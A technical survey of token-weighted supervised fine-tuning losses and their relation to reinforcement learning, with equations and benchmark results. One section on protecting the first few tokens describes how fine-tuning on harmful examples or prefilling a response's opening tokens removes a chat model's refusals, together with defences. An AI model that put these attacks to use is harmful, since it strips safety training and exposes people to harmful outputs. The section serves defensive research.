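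Which loss worked better also depended on model size when the data stayed the same. For general instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 models, $-\log p$ worked better at 3 billion parameters and $-p$ at 14 billion. For instruction tuning in languages with little training text, $-\log p$ worked better with both models tested.

Average probability measures a model's familiarity with the text rather than its skill. LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the mathematical solutions an average probability of 0.76 but scored only 0.91 on the benchmarks before training. The rule also has exceptions. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 15,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 with verified answers, plain SFT scored 40.55 and probability weighting scored 32.20. When they trained the same model on NuminaMath, SFT scored 23.88 and probability weighting scored 37.33. Cleaner data might explain the difference, since improbable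 tokens in verified solutions are less likely to be mistakes, but the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did far better with probability weighting even on those solutions, at 39.00 against 19.71. A developer can use average probability to decide which loss to try first, but should still compare the two on held-out tasks.

### Sharpening towards the most common token

SFT copies the demonstrators' proportions, and DFT does not. If 70 contractors in 100 begin with "Paris" and 30 with "The", minimising $-p$ means maximising the chance that a token sampled from the model matches a randomly chosen demonstration. With probability $p$ on "Paris" and the rest on "The", that chance is

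$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is greatest at $p = 1$. A faithful copy would match 58% of the time, while a model that always begins with "Paris" matches 70% of the time.

Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that each round of training holds the weights fixed and reaches the optimum for those weights. If $q(v)$ is the frequency of token $v$ in the data, then

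$$p_{k+1}(v) \propto p_k(v)\, q(v).$$

Each round multiplies the model's probabilities by the data frequencies again, so the most common token ends up with all the probability if no other token is equally common and the model gave it some probability at the start. If the model began with 0.1 on "Paris" and 0.9 on "The", "Paris" would reach 0.59 after three rounds and 0.88 after five. When tokens are equally common in the data, the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change.

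This has the same effect as sampling at a low temperature after SFT, but builds it into the weights. It removes rare errors and makes majority errors certain. Unlike a low temperature, which the developer can raise at any time, a sharpened distribution is hard to undo.

Real training takes small steps, and a typical dataset shows each prompt once, so the most common token in a given context is the demonstrated one. The outcome then depends on how training on one context changes the model's predictions in others. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with DFT on 10,000 medical questions and tracked its predictions on 64 held-out examples. They sorted the response tokens into five groups by initial probability. Probabilities in the top groups rose to nearly one, while those in the bottom groups fell towards zero. The model's initial probabilities thus had a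 lasting influence, although they have none in the limit that Hu and colleagues describe. Initially improbable tokens get such small weights that updates from other examples can outweigh their own updates before their probabilities rise.

Sharpening improves accuracy when a user takes one answer, but it can lower the chance that at least one of many answers is correct. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT raised average accuracy from SFT's 23.54% to 35.89%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 55.52% to 53.86%. The model before fine-tuning solved 64.12% at least once. Hu and colleagues found a larger drop for the same model with eight attempts, from 57.54% to 49.81%. With Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT did better than SFT on both measures in both studies, but it still solved fewer problems over many attempts than the model did before fine-tuning.

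One remedy is to take the weights from a frozen copy of the starting model, so that the target no longer moves. Hu and colleagues show that the optimum is then proportional to $q(v)$ times the frozen model's probability. In the contractors' example, suppose the frozen model assigns 0.5 to "Paris" and 0.3 to "The". The products are 0.35 and 0.09, so the fine-tuned model would settle at 0.80 and 0.20. It would still favour "Paris" more than the demonstrators did, but only by a fixed amount.

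Wang and colleagues' method, PriFT, does this. In its simplest form it differs from DFT only in which model supplies the probability, yet average accuracy rose from 35.89 to 39.65, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 53.86 to 68.62. The weights also take little compute, because the developer can calculate one number per token before training starts. Freezing alone isn't enough, because the weights became markedly less useful when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on as few as 2,000 examples before freezing it.

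### Anchoring the whole distribution

A second remedy keeps DFT's changing weights and penalises movement away from the starting model. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trace DFT's instability to a feedback loop in which the model concentrates on a shrinking part of the training data and drifts ever further from where it began. Their loss, ASFT, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

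where the KL term is averaged over positions in the data and the main experiments use $\lambda = 0.05$.

In the framework of Xie and colleagues, the observed token's share of the target is $\gamma = p/(p + \lambda)$, and the reference model's distribution makes up the rest. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the share is 0.91 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.17 for one with probability 0.01. ASFT therefore holds the model near its starting distribution at the positions where DFT would barely train it. The two methods make the same update on the first step, because the model still matches the reference model and the penalty's gradient is zero.

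Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and tested it on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Its average score before training was 31.38.

| Training examples | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| 30,000 | 36.02 | 31.33 | 33.14 | 42.01 |
| 100,000 | 35.71 | 31.85 | 38.06 | 39.98 |

With 10,000 examples, DFT alone hurt performance, as did adding the penalty to plain SFT, but combining DFT with the penalty gained more than 10 points. A separate comparison in the paper gives DFT an even lower score, 25.97. Drift can't fully explain DFT's poor results with 10,000 examples, because its scores rose steadily with more data and overtook SFT's at 100,000.

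The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, ASFT scored 30.50 and DFT 26.04 after 100,000 examples, but DFT was slightly ahead after 30,000. On code with LLaMA-2-7B, ASFT averaged 27.0, SFT 26.4 and DFT 19.8. Wang and colleagues' tests support the claim that the anchor limits sharpening. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ASFT matched DFT's average accuracy and solved 60.85% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, 7 points more than DFT.

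Computing the penalty requires the reference model's full distribution at every position, so a straightforward implementation keeps two models in memory. For LLaMA-2-7B, this raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and lengthened training by about a quarter. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters, and switches them off to recover the reference model, used 41 gigabytes and scored 39.45 on the medical tests.

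### What a low probability means

Each of these methods needs a rule for demonstrated tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. Such a token may be an error or an arbitrary choice of words that the model has no reason to copy, or it may be part of the fact or step that the developer collected the data to teach. A probability of 0.01 is not enough to tell these cases apart. SFT gives the token full weight in all of them, while DFT reduces its weight.

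In mathematics, noise seems to be the better explanation for low-probability tokens when the model has already seen a lot of mathematics. Li and colleagues kept the ordinary SFT loss but dropped every token with a probability below 0.2, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 17.00 to 32.04, close to the 32.75 it reached with $-p$. They attribute most of SFT's shortfall to the least probable tenth of tokens. Wu and colleagues found that the training tokens that remained least probable after DFT were mainly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas, which a model loses little by failing to predict.

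The probabilities the model gives to other tokens also help explain why a token is improbable. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a solution that contains the word "essentially" where "basically" would also have worked. The model spreads its probability over many such words, so each one is improbable. If the solution then gives 6 as the answer when the model was nearly sure of 5, that disagreement deserves more attention.

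Their method, RankTuner, compares the demonstrated token's rank $R$ among the model's predictions with $\mathbb{E}[R]$, the rank that a token sampled from the model would have on average. The weight is

$$w = 2^{\,f(\mathbb{E}[R]) - f(R)}, \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{\log_2(x+1)}.$$

Suppose the demonstrated token has probability 0.05. If the model gives another token the remaining 0.95, the demonstrated token ranks second, $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is 1.05 and RankTuner's weight is 1.26. If twenty tokens are equally likely and the demonstrated one ranks tenth, $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is 10.5 and the weight is 1.00. DFT would give the demonstrated token a weight of 0.05 in both cases. RankTuner's weights always lie between 0.5 and 2, so its correction is much gentler than DFT's.

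Yu and colleagues tested the indicator by inserting noise into training text. The 10% of tokens it ranked highest contained 26% of the noise, compared with 40% for a ranking based on probability alone and 55% for one based on entropy. A random 10% of tokens would have contained about 10% of the noise, so the indicator still gives noise extra weight.

Entropy also doesn't settle the hardest case, in which the model confidently predicts one token and the demonstration has another, because the model's own predictions can't show which is wrong. The label is wrong if the model predicts "Paris" as the capital of France and the data has "Lyon", but the model is wrong if it predicts "Istanbul" as the capital of Turkey and the data has "Ankara". RankTuner gives both "Lyon" and "Ankara" a high weight. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, gives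 the most weight to positions where the model is uncertain, so the model learns little from either the error or the correction.

Hu and colleagues use the correct final answer as outside evidence for setting the weights. They add it to the prompt of a frozen copy of the starting model, then weight each token by the probability this copy gives it. The prompt of the model being trained does not include the answer. By Bayes' rule, the weight equals the token's ordinary probability multiplied by the factor by which the token changes the probability of the correct answer. A token with probability 0.1 that doubles the chance of reaching the answer gets a weight of 0.2. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method scored 42.73, against 38.68 for PriFT and 35.93 for DFT, and it also scored highest when the model had eight attempts. For code, where no short answer exists, they gave the frozen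 model a description of the algorithm instead.

Xie and colleagues propose a loss that uses DFT's weight for the observed token and fills the rest of the target with a blend of the model's distribution and a teacher model's, so the model can still learn when the observed token is improbable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 38.05 with this loss and 32.94 with probability weighting alone. Both methods depend on the quality of the information they add. For example, a wrong final answer would raise the weight of the steps that lead to it.

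### Protecting the first few tokens

Weights can also depend on a token's position. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use such weights to stop fine-tuning from undoing a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. They found that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when they started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot".

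Fine-tuning can easily remove a refusal that depends on its opening words. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The first tokens of those answers were very improbable, so they had the largest gradients. After six gradient steps, the share of harmful responses had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Their constrained loss reduces a token's weight as its probability moves away from its starting value:

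$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and the reference is the model before fine-tuning. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its starting probability, the gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho^{\beta_t}}.$$

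At the start of training, $\rho = 1$, so every weight is 1 and the first step is the same as in SFT. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how quickly the weight then falls. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

| Increase in the token's probability | Weight, $\beta_t = 0.1$ | Weight, $\beta_t = 0.5$ | Weight, $\beta_t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
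| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twofold | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Tenfold | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

DFT does the reverse and gives a token more weight as it becomes more probable. The constrained loss also measures change as a ratio, which matters for refusals. If a harmful opening starts with a probability of one in a million, it is still very rare after a tenfold rise, but by then the loss has almost stopped training the second to fifth tokens.

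Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples with this loss raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary SFT. The loss also made fine-tuning on harmless data safer. After training on summaries of conversations, the harmful rate was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% after ordinary SFT, while the quality score for the summaries was 50.1 instead of 51.7. Performance dropped more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A second model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, lost no accuracy there.

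The constraint preserves a model's refusals but doesn't make them hold after a response has begun harmfully. When an attacker wrote the first five tokens of the response, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time, and keeping the model close to its original state doesn't fix that. To address this, Qi and colleagues wrote training examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and counted only the refusal in the loss. The attack's success rate fell to 2.8%. The constrained loss also protects a model only if its owner controls the training, as in a company's fine-tuning service, because anyone with a copy of the weights can use ordinary SFT.

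Later losses apply similar limits to every response token. ASFT penalises drift. Proximal SFT, which Xie and colleagues include in their survey of variants, sets a token's gradient to zero once the token's probability exceeds a fixed multiple of its probability under an earlier copy of the model. Both losses are meant to limit drift in general, whereas Qi and colleagues chose which positions to protect by finding where safety training had changed the model.

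## Supervised fine-tuning as reward maximisation

DFT and most related methods weight each token using the model's own probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes the response, and the weight comes from a reward for that response. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, described reinforcement learning as supervised learning on data that improve during training. More recent papers argue, conversely, that SFT is already a form of reinforcement learning. Their algebra is mostly sound, but some of their conclusions go beyond what it supports.

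### The policy gradient

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for a response. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the model's own responses:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The reward of a given response doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training can change $J$ only through the probabilities. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and therefore

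$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right].$$

This is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates it by sampling a response, computing the gradient that SFT would use for that text, and multiplying by the reward. The direction in which SFT moves the parameters is

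$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[ \sum_t 1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right].$$

The gradients used in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both sums of a coefficient times the gradient of a log-probability. Davis and Recht (2025) remark in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning for language models looks like supervised learning on outputs the model generated.

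The source of the text matters as much as the coefficient. If every response that the model samples gets a coefficient of 1, the expected update is zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Training a model on its own unfiltered output therefore leaves it unchanged on average, while using the same coefficient on text from another source gives SFT. The result also lets a developer subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average reward for the prompt, from every reward without changing the expected gradient. A well-chosen baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The difference $r - b$ is called the advantage.

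Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. A and B are correct and get a reward of 1, while C is wrong and gets 0. The average reward is 0.6, and subtracting it as a baseline gives coefficients of +0.4 for A and B and −0.6 for C. The expected push on each logit is the answer's probability times its coefficient, which is +0.20 for A, +0.04 for B and −0.24 for C. A gets five times the push of B only because the model samples it five times as often. SFT on demonstrations of B would instead give a push of +0.9 to B's logit and −0.5 to A's, although A is just as correct.

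### From rejection sampling to GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) compares post-training methods by their data source and by the number that multiplies each token's gradient, which it calls the gradient coefficient. In the table, $\hat A$ is an advantage and $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Coefficient on each response token |
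|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The model, usually an earlier copy | 1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0 |
| REINFORCE | The current model | $r$, or $r - b$ with a baseline |
| PPO | The model from a few updates ago | $\rho_t \hat A_t$, or 0 once clipped |
| GRPO | As in PPO, several responses per prompt | $\rho_t \hat A_i$, or 0 once clipped |

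Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples several responses to each prompt, discards those that fail a check and runs ordinary SFT on the rest. STaR (2022) applied this to reasoning. When the model fails a question, STaR gives it the right answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads to that answer, then retrains on all the successful reasoning and repeats. ReST (2023) samples a large batch of responses and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the reward threshold each time, before sampling again.

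Shao and colleagues compared rejection sampling from the frozen SFT model with rejection sampling from the current model. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two methods did about equally well early in training, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later. They explain that the current model is nearly the same as the SFT model at first and becomes less similar as training continues.

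Because PPO makes several updates on each batch, the responses soon come from a slightly outdated model, and the ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for this at each token. The clipping mask applies if the advantage is positive and $\rho_t$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, or if the advantage is negative and $\rho_t$ is below $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%. To estimate advantages, PPO trains a second network, the value model, which predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. It is typically about as large as the language model, so it adds a lot of memory and computation.

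Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to avoid the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average as the baseline:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If one of the four responses is correct, its tokens get an advantage of 1.73 and the tokens of the other three get −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

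In their main experiment, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question and made one update per batch, so $\rho_t$ was 1 and clipping had no effect. Apart from a KL penalty, their GRPO update was therefore an SFT update on the model's own text with positive and negative weights. It also averaged over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. This averaging favours short answers in SFT, and in GRPO it also gives each token of a long wrong answer a smaller penalty than each token of a short wrong answer.

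Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning. On their mathematics tests, the model scored 28.66 with PPO and 32.00 with GRPO, compared with 23.97 after rejection-sampling fine-tuning. PPO and GRPO used fresh samples, negative coefficients and a learning rate fifty times lower, so it is unclear from the scores which of these differences helped.

### SFT as a lower bound on reward

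Qin and Springenberg (2025) argue in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the average reward. They assume that a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generated the responses, that training starts from this policy, that each response has a reward of 0 or 1, and that the developer keeps only the responses with reward 1.

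The first step rewrites the model's average reward as an average over the reference policy's responses. With $u = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[u\, r(x,y)].$$

This equation requires that the reference policy gives nonzero probability to every response the model can produce. Otherwise, the right-hand side leaves out some of the model's rewards and is smaller than $J$, so a lower bound on it is still a lower bound on $J$.

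The second step uses the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, which holds for every positive $u$ and is an equality only at $u = 1$. Substituting it gives

$$J(\theta) \ge c + c\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $c$ is the reference policy's success rate and $q$ is the distribution of the responses that pass the filter. Only $\log \pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, and its average over $q$ is what SFT maximises.

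In the example with three answers, 83.3% of the model's correct samples are A and 16.7% are B. The table gives the bound built from those samples, and the reverse KL divergence from the starting model.

| Policy | A | B | C | Reward | Bound | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After SFT on its correct samples | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.51 |
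| After SFT on B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $-\infty$ | 2.30 |

The bound equals the reward at the starting policy, so any policy that raises the bound also has a higher reward than the starting policy. Both fine-tuned models reach a perfect reward, but the one trained on its own correct samples keeps the starting policy's ratio of A to B. Of all the policies that never answer C, it has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting policy.

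The guarantee is much weaker for human demonstrations. Suppose that contractors always answer B. They are then the reference policy, with a success rate of 1, and the bound on the model's reward is $1 + \log 0.1 = -1.30$. The model's actual reward is 0.6, and no policy can have a negative reward, so the bound is uninformative until the model's probability of B exceeds 0.37. The argument therefore applies better to rejection-sampling fine-tuning than to SFT on text from other sources.

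Qin and Springenberg point out that the bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference policy. If every response is either right or wrong, the bound's maximum is $c(1 - \log c)$, where $c$ is the reference policy's success rate. The maximum is 0.906 for $c = 0.6$ but only 0.056 for $c = 0.01$, although a policy that reaches it has an expected reward of 1 in both cases. The looseness does no harm here because any policy that maximises the bound also maximises the reward.

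When success depends partly on luck, the two maxima differ. Qin and Springenberg give the example of a machine with two arms. The right arm always gives a reward of 1, and the left arm gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy pulls each arm equally often, two-thirds of the successful pulls are of the right arm. SFT on the successes copies this ratio and gets an average reward of 5/6, while a policy that always pulled the right arm would get 1. The bound is minus infinity for that policy because it gives zero probability to the left pulls in the filtered data. For a language model, the left arm might be a flawed method that reaches the correct answer half the time. A filter that checks only final answers would keep half of the solutions that use this method.

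If the developer repeats the process, sampling from the fine-tuned policy each time, the share of left pulls falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/5 and 1/9. Qin and Springenberg describe the ReST family of methods as repeatedly optimising their bound in this way.

Qin and Springenberg also propose importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), a correction that needs no new samples. It multiplies each response's loss by $\tilde\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\tilde\pi$ is a slightly older copy of the model. If $\tilde\pi$ were the current model, the update would be exactly the policy gradient, estimated from old data, and in the example the model would learn to pull only the right arm. But the ratio for a long response is a product of thousands of token ratios and can become extreme, so iw-SFT clips and smooths it.

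Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces by a Google model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, iw-SFT scored 66.7% and ordinary SFT on the same traces scored 56.7%, a difference of three questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%. They didn't have the Google model's probabilities and used the starting model as the reference instead, so the weights were not those that the theory requires. Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage on medical questions, where iw-SFT averaged 36.34 and SFT 33.37.

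Zhu and colleagues also use this framework to explain DFT. They state that DFT optimises a strictly tighter bound than SFT whenever the model gives different probabilities to different demonstrations, but this can't be true in general, because the SFT bound equals the reward at the start of training and no lower bound can be tighter there. Their proof compares the two bounds after dropping constants that differ between them. With the constants restored, the bounds at the start of training in the three-answer example are 0.41 for DFT and 0.60 for SFT. At the SFT optimum, DFT's bound is slightly tighter, at 0.92 against 0.91.

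### The exact-match identity

Wu and colleagues derived DFT from a different argument, which requires no inequality. Take one demonstration $y^*$, and give a response a reward of 1 if it matches $y^*$ exactly and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

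The left-hand side is the SFT update. The right-hand side is a policy gradient with the exact-match reward and an extra weight of $1/\pi_\theta$. The two are equal because only $y^*$ contributes to the average, and the model samples it with probability $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, which cancels the weight.

Wu and colleagues conclude from this identity that SFT has an ill-posed reward. When the model gives a demonstration a low probability, the weight is very large, which they say leads to disproportionate gradients and unstable training. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation and describes SFT as a degenerate case of reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward and high variance.

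The cancellation that proves the identity also undermines this conclusion, because SFT takes $y^*$ from the dataset and applies a coefficient of 1 every time. If the model gave $y^*$ a probability of one in a million, an algorithm that sampled from the model would, on average, make no update for 999,999 samples in a million and an update multiplied by a million for the remaining one, so its updates would have enormous variance.

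Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, also write SFT as a policy loss, with a coefficient of 1. The gradient on the demonstrated token's logit therefore never exceeds 1 in size, even when the token is very improbable. They also note that averaging over the model's own next tokens doesn't make the training on-policy, because the text before each token still comes from the demonstration.

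Davis and Recht describe an algorithm that would make the equivalence literal by sampling from the model until a response matches the demonstration, then making an ordinary supervised update. They call it "not very practical". A 500-token demonstration with a probability of 0.5 per token would take about $3 \times 10^{150}$ samples to match.

SFT can still be unstable. Improbable tokens have the largest logit gradients, and the resulting change in the parameters depends on the rest of the network. This follows from the ordinary SFT gradient, so the identity adds no evidence. DFT's results don't confirm the diagnosis either, because the identity concerns whole responses, while DFT's gains depend on weighting each token separately.

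### One estimator for SFT and reinforcement learning

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, start from a single objective that combines reward with closeness to demonstrations:

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \mu\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta), \qquad \mu \ge 0.$$

Its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

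The first is the policy gradient and the second is $\mu$ times the SFT update. Lv and colleagues then write the updates of many methods in one form:

$$\text{mask} \times \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{den}}} \times \hat A \times \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{den}}$ is the probability each method puts in the denominator. SFT uses the current model's probability and an advantage of 1, which gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. PPO uses the probability under the model that sampled the text, which gives the coefficient $\rho_t \hat A_t$. PPO's mask is the clipping rule. Some methods that mix demonstrations with reinforcement learning set the denominator to 1 because the probability of a demonstration under its author is unknown. Lv and colleagues say that this introduces bias, and that the theory doesn't fully justify SFT's choice of denominator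 either.

The form is accurate, but it omits the data source. SFT and a REINFORCE update with an advantage of 1 have the same expression in this form, although the expected REINFORCE update is zero if every sample has that advantage.

Lv and colleagues also conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning optimise one common objective without intrinsic conflict. This is true of their sum, since any two objectives can be added and the result maximised, but the two can still favour different probabilities for the same answer. Suppose again that 70% of demonstrations give "Paris" as the capital of France and 30% give "Lyon", and that only "Paris" earns a reward. The optimal probability of "Lyon" then depends on $\mu$.

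| Weight on demonstrations, $\mu$ | Optimal probability of "Lyon" |
|---|---|
| 0 (reward only) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| No reward term (SFT) | 0.30 |

When a demonstration gives the answer "Lyon", SFT raises the probability of that answer, while the reward term lowers it. Methods with gradients of the same form can therefore have different optima.

Combining SFT and reinforcement learning can still be useful. Lv and colleagues' method, Hybrid Post-Training, chooses between them for each question according to how often the model's sampled answers are correct. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 7 points higher on AIME 2024 than the strongest alternative they tested. Demonstrations are most useful where the model's own samples almost never succeed, which would explain the gain even if SFT and reinforcement learning did not share an objective.

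### Raising the success probability or its logarithm

A closer connection between the two appears if one considers outcomes instead of individual responses. Let $p$ be the total probability that the model gives to correct responses to a prompt. With a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for others, the average reward is $p$, so reinforcement learning raises $p$. Maximum likelihood would raise $\log p$, and

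$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\, \nabla_\theta p.$$

For a single prompt, the gradients of $p$ and $\log p$ point in the same direction, but the gradient of $\log p$ is larger by a factor of $1/p$. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gets a hundred times as much weight under $\log p$ as under $p$.

If only one response is correct and the dataset contains it, $\log p$ is exactly what SFT maximises. If many are correct, SFT also tries to match their proportions in the data, and $\log p$ ignores those proportions. For demonstrations that are all correct, the two are related by

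$$-\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le \log p.$$

The two sides are equal when the model divides its probability among the correct answers in the same proportions as the data. In the three-answer example, both sides are $\log 0.6$ at the start and zero after SFT on the model's correct samples, so the bound on $\log p$ is tight at both points. The gap between 0.906 and 1 in Qin and Springenberg's bound comes from replacing $u$ with $1 + \log u$.

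Rejection sampling provides a way to estimate the gradient of $\log p$. Since $\nabla_\theta p$ is the sum of $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over correct responses, dividing it by $p$ gives the average over correct responses alone:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \mid y \text{ is correct}].$$

Suppose the model writes $N$ responses and $K$ of them are correct. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the correct ones and divides by $N$. Dividing by $K$ instead moves the objective from $p$ towards $\log p$. Tajwar and colleagues (2026) call this method MaxRL in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*.

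It doesn't reach $\log p$ exactly, because there is nothing to average when no response is correct. To find what it does optimise, Tajwar and colleagues expand the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ samples all fail, so pass@k, the chance that at least one is correct, is $1-(1-p)^k$. The gradient of $\log p$ is therefore the sum, over all $k \geq 1$, of the gradient of pass@k divided by $k$. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Tajwar and colleagues prove that dividing by $K$ gives, on average, the first $N$ terms, so drawing more samples changes the objective as well as reducing noise. Davis and Recht had derived the same function for rejection sampling a few months earlier. *RL2ML* (2026) extends the exact match between estimator and objective to a wider family of objectives between $p$ and $\log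 p$.

In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards multiplies the gradient of $p$ by about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Davis and Recht show that the corresponding objective is close to the arcsine of $\sqrt{p}$. The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies $\nabla_\theta p$.

| Success probability | REINFORCE | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
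| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives extra weight both to prompts that the model almost always solves and to those it rarely solves. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the loss of variety in models trained with GRPO. A developer who wants at least one success in many attempts can also optimise pass@k directly. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that this reweights the ordinary gradient by the chance that the other $k-1$ samples all fail, so it gives very little weight to prompts that the model already solves often.

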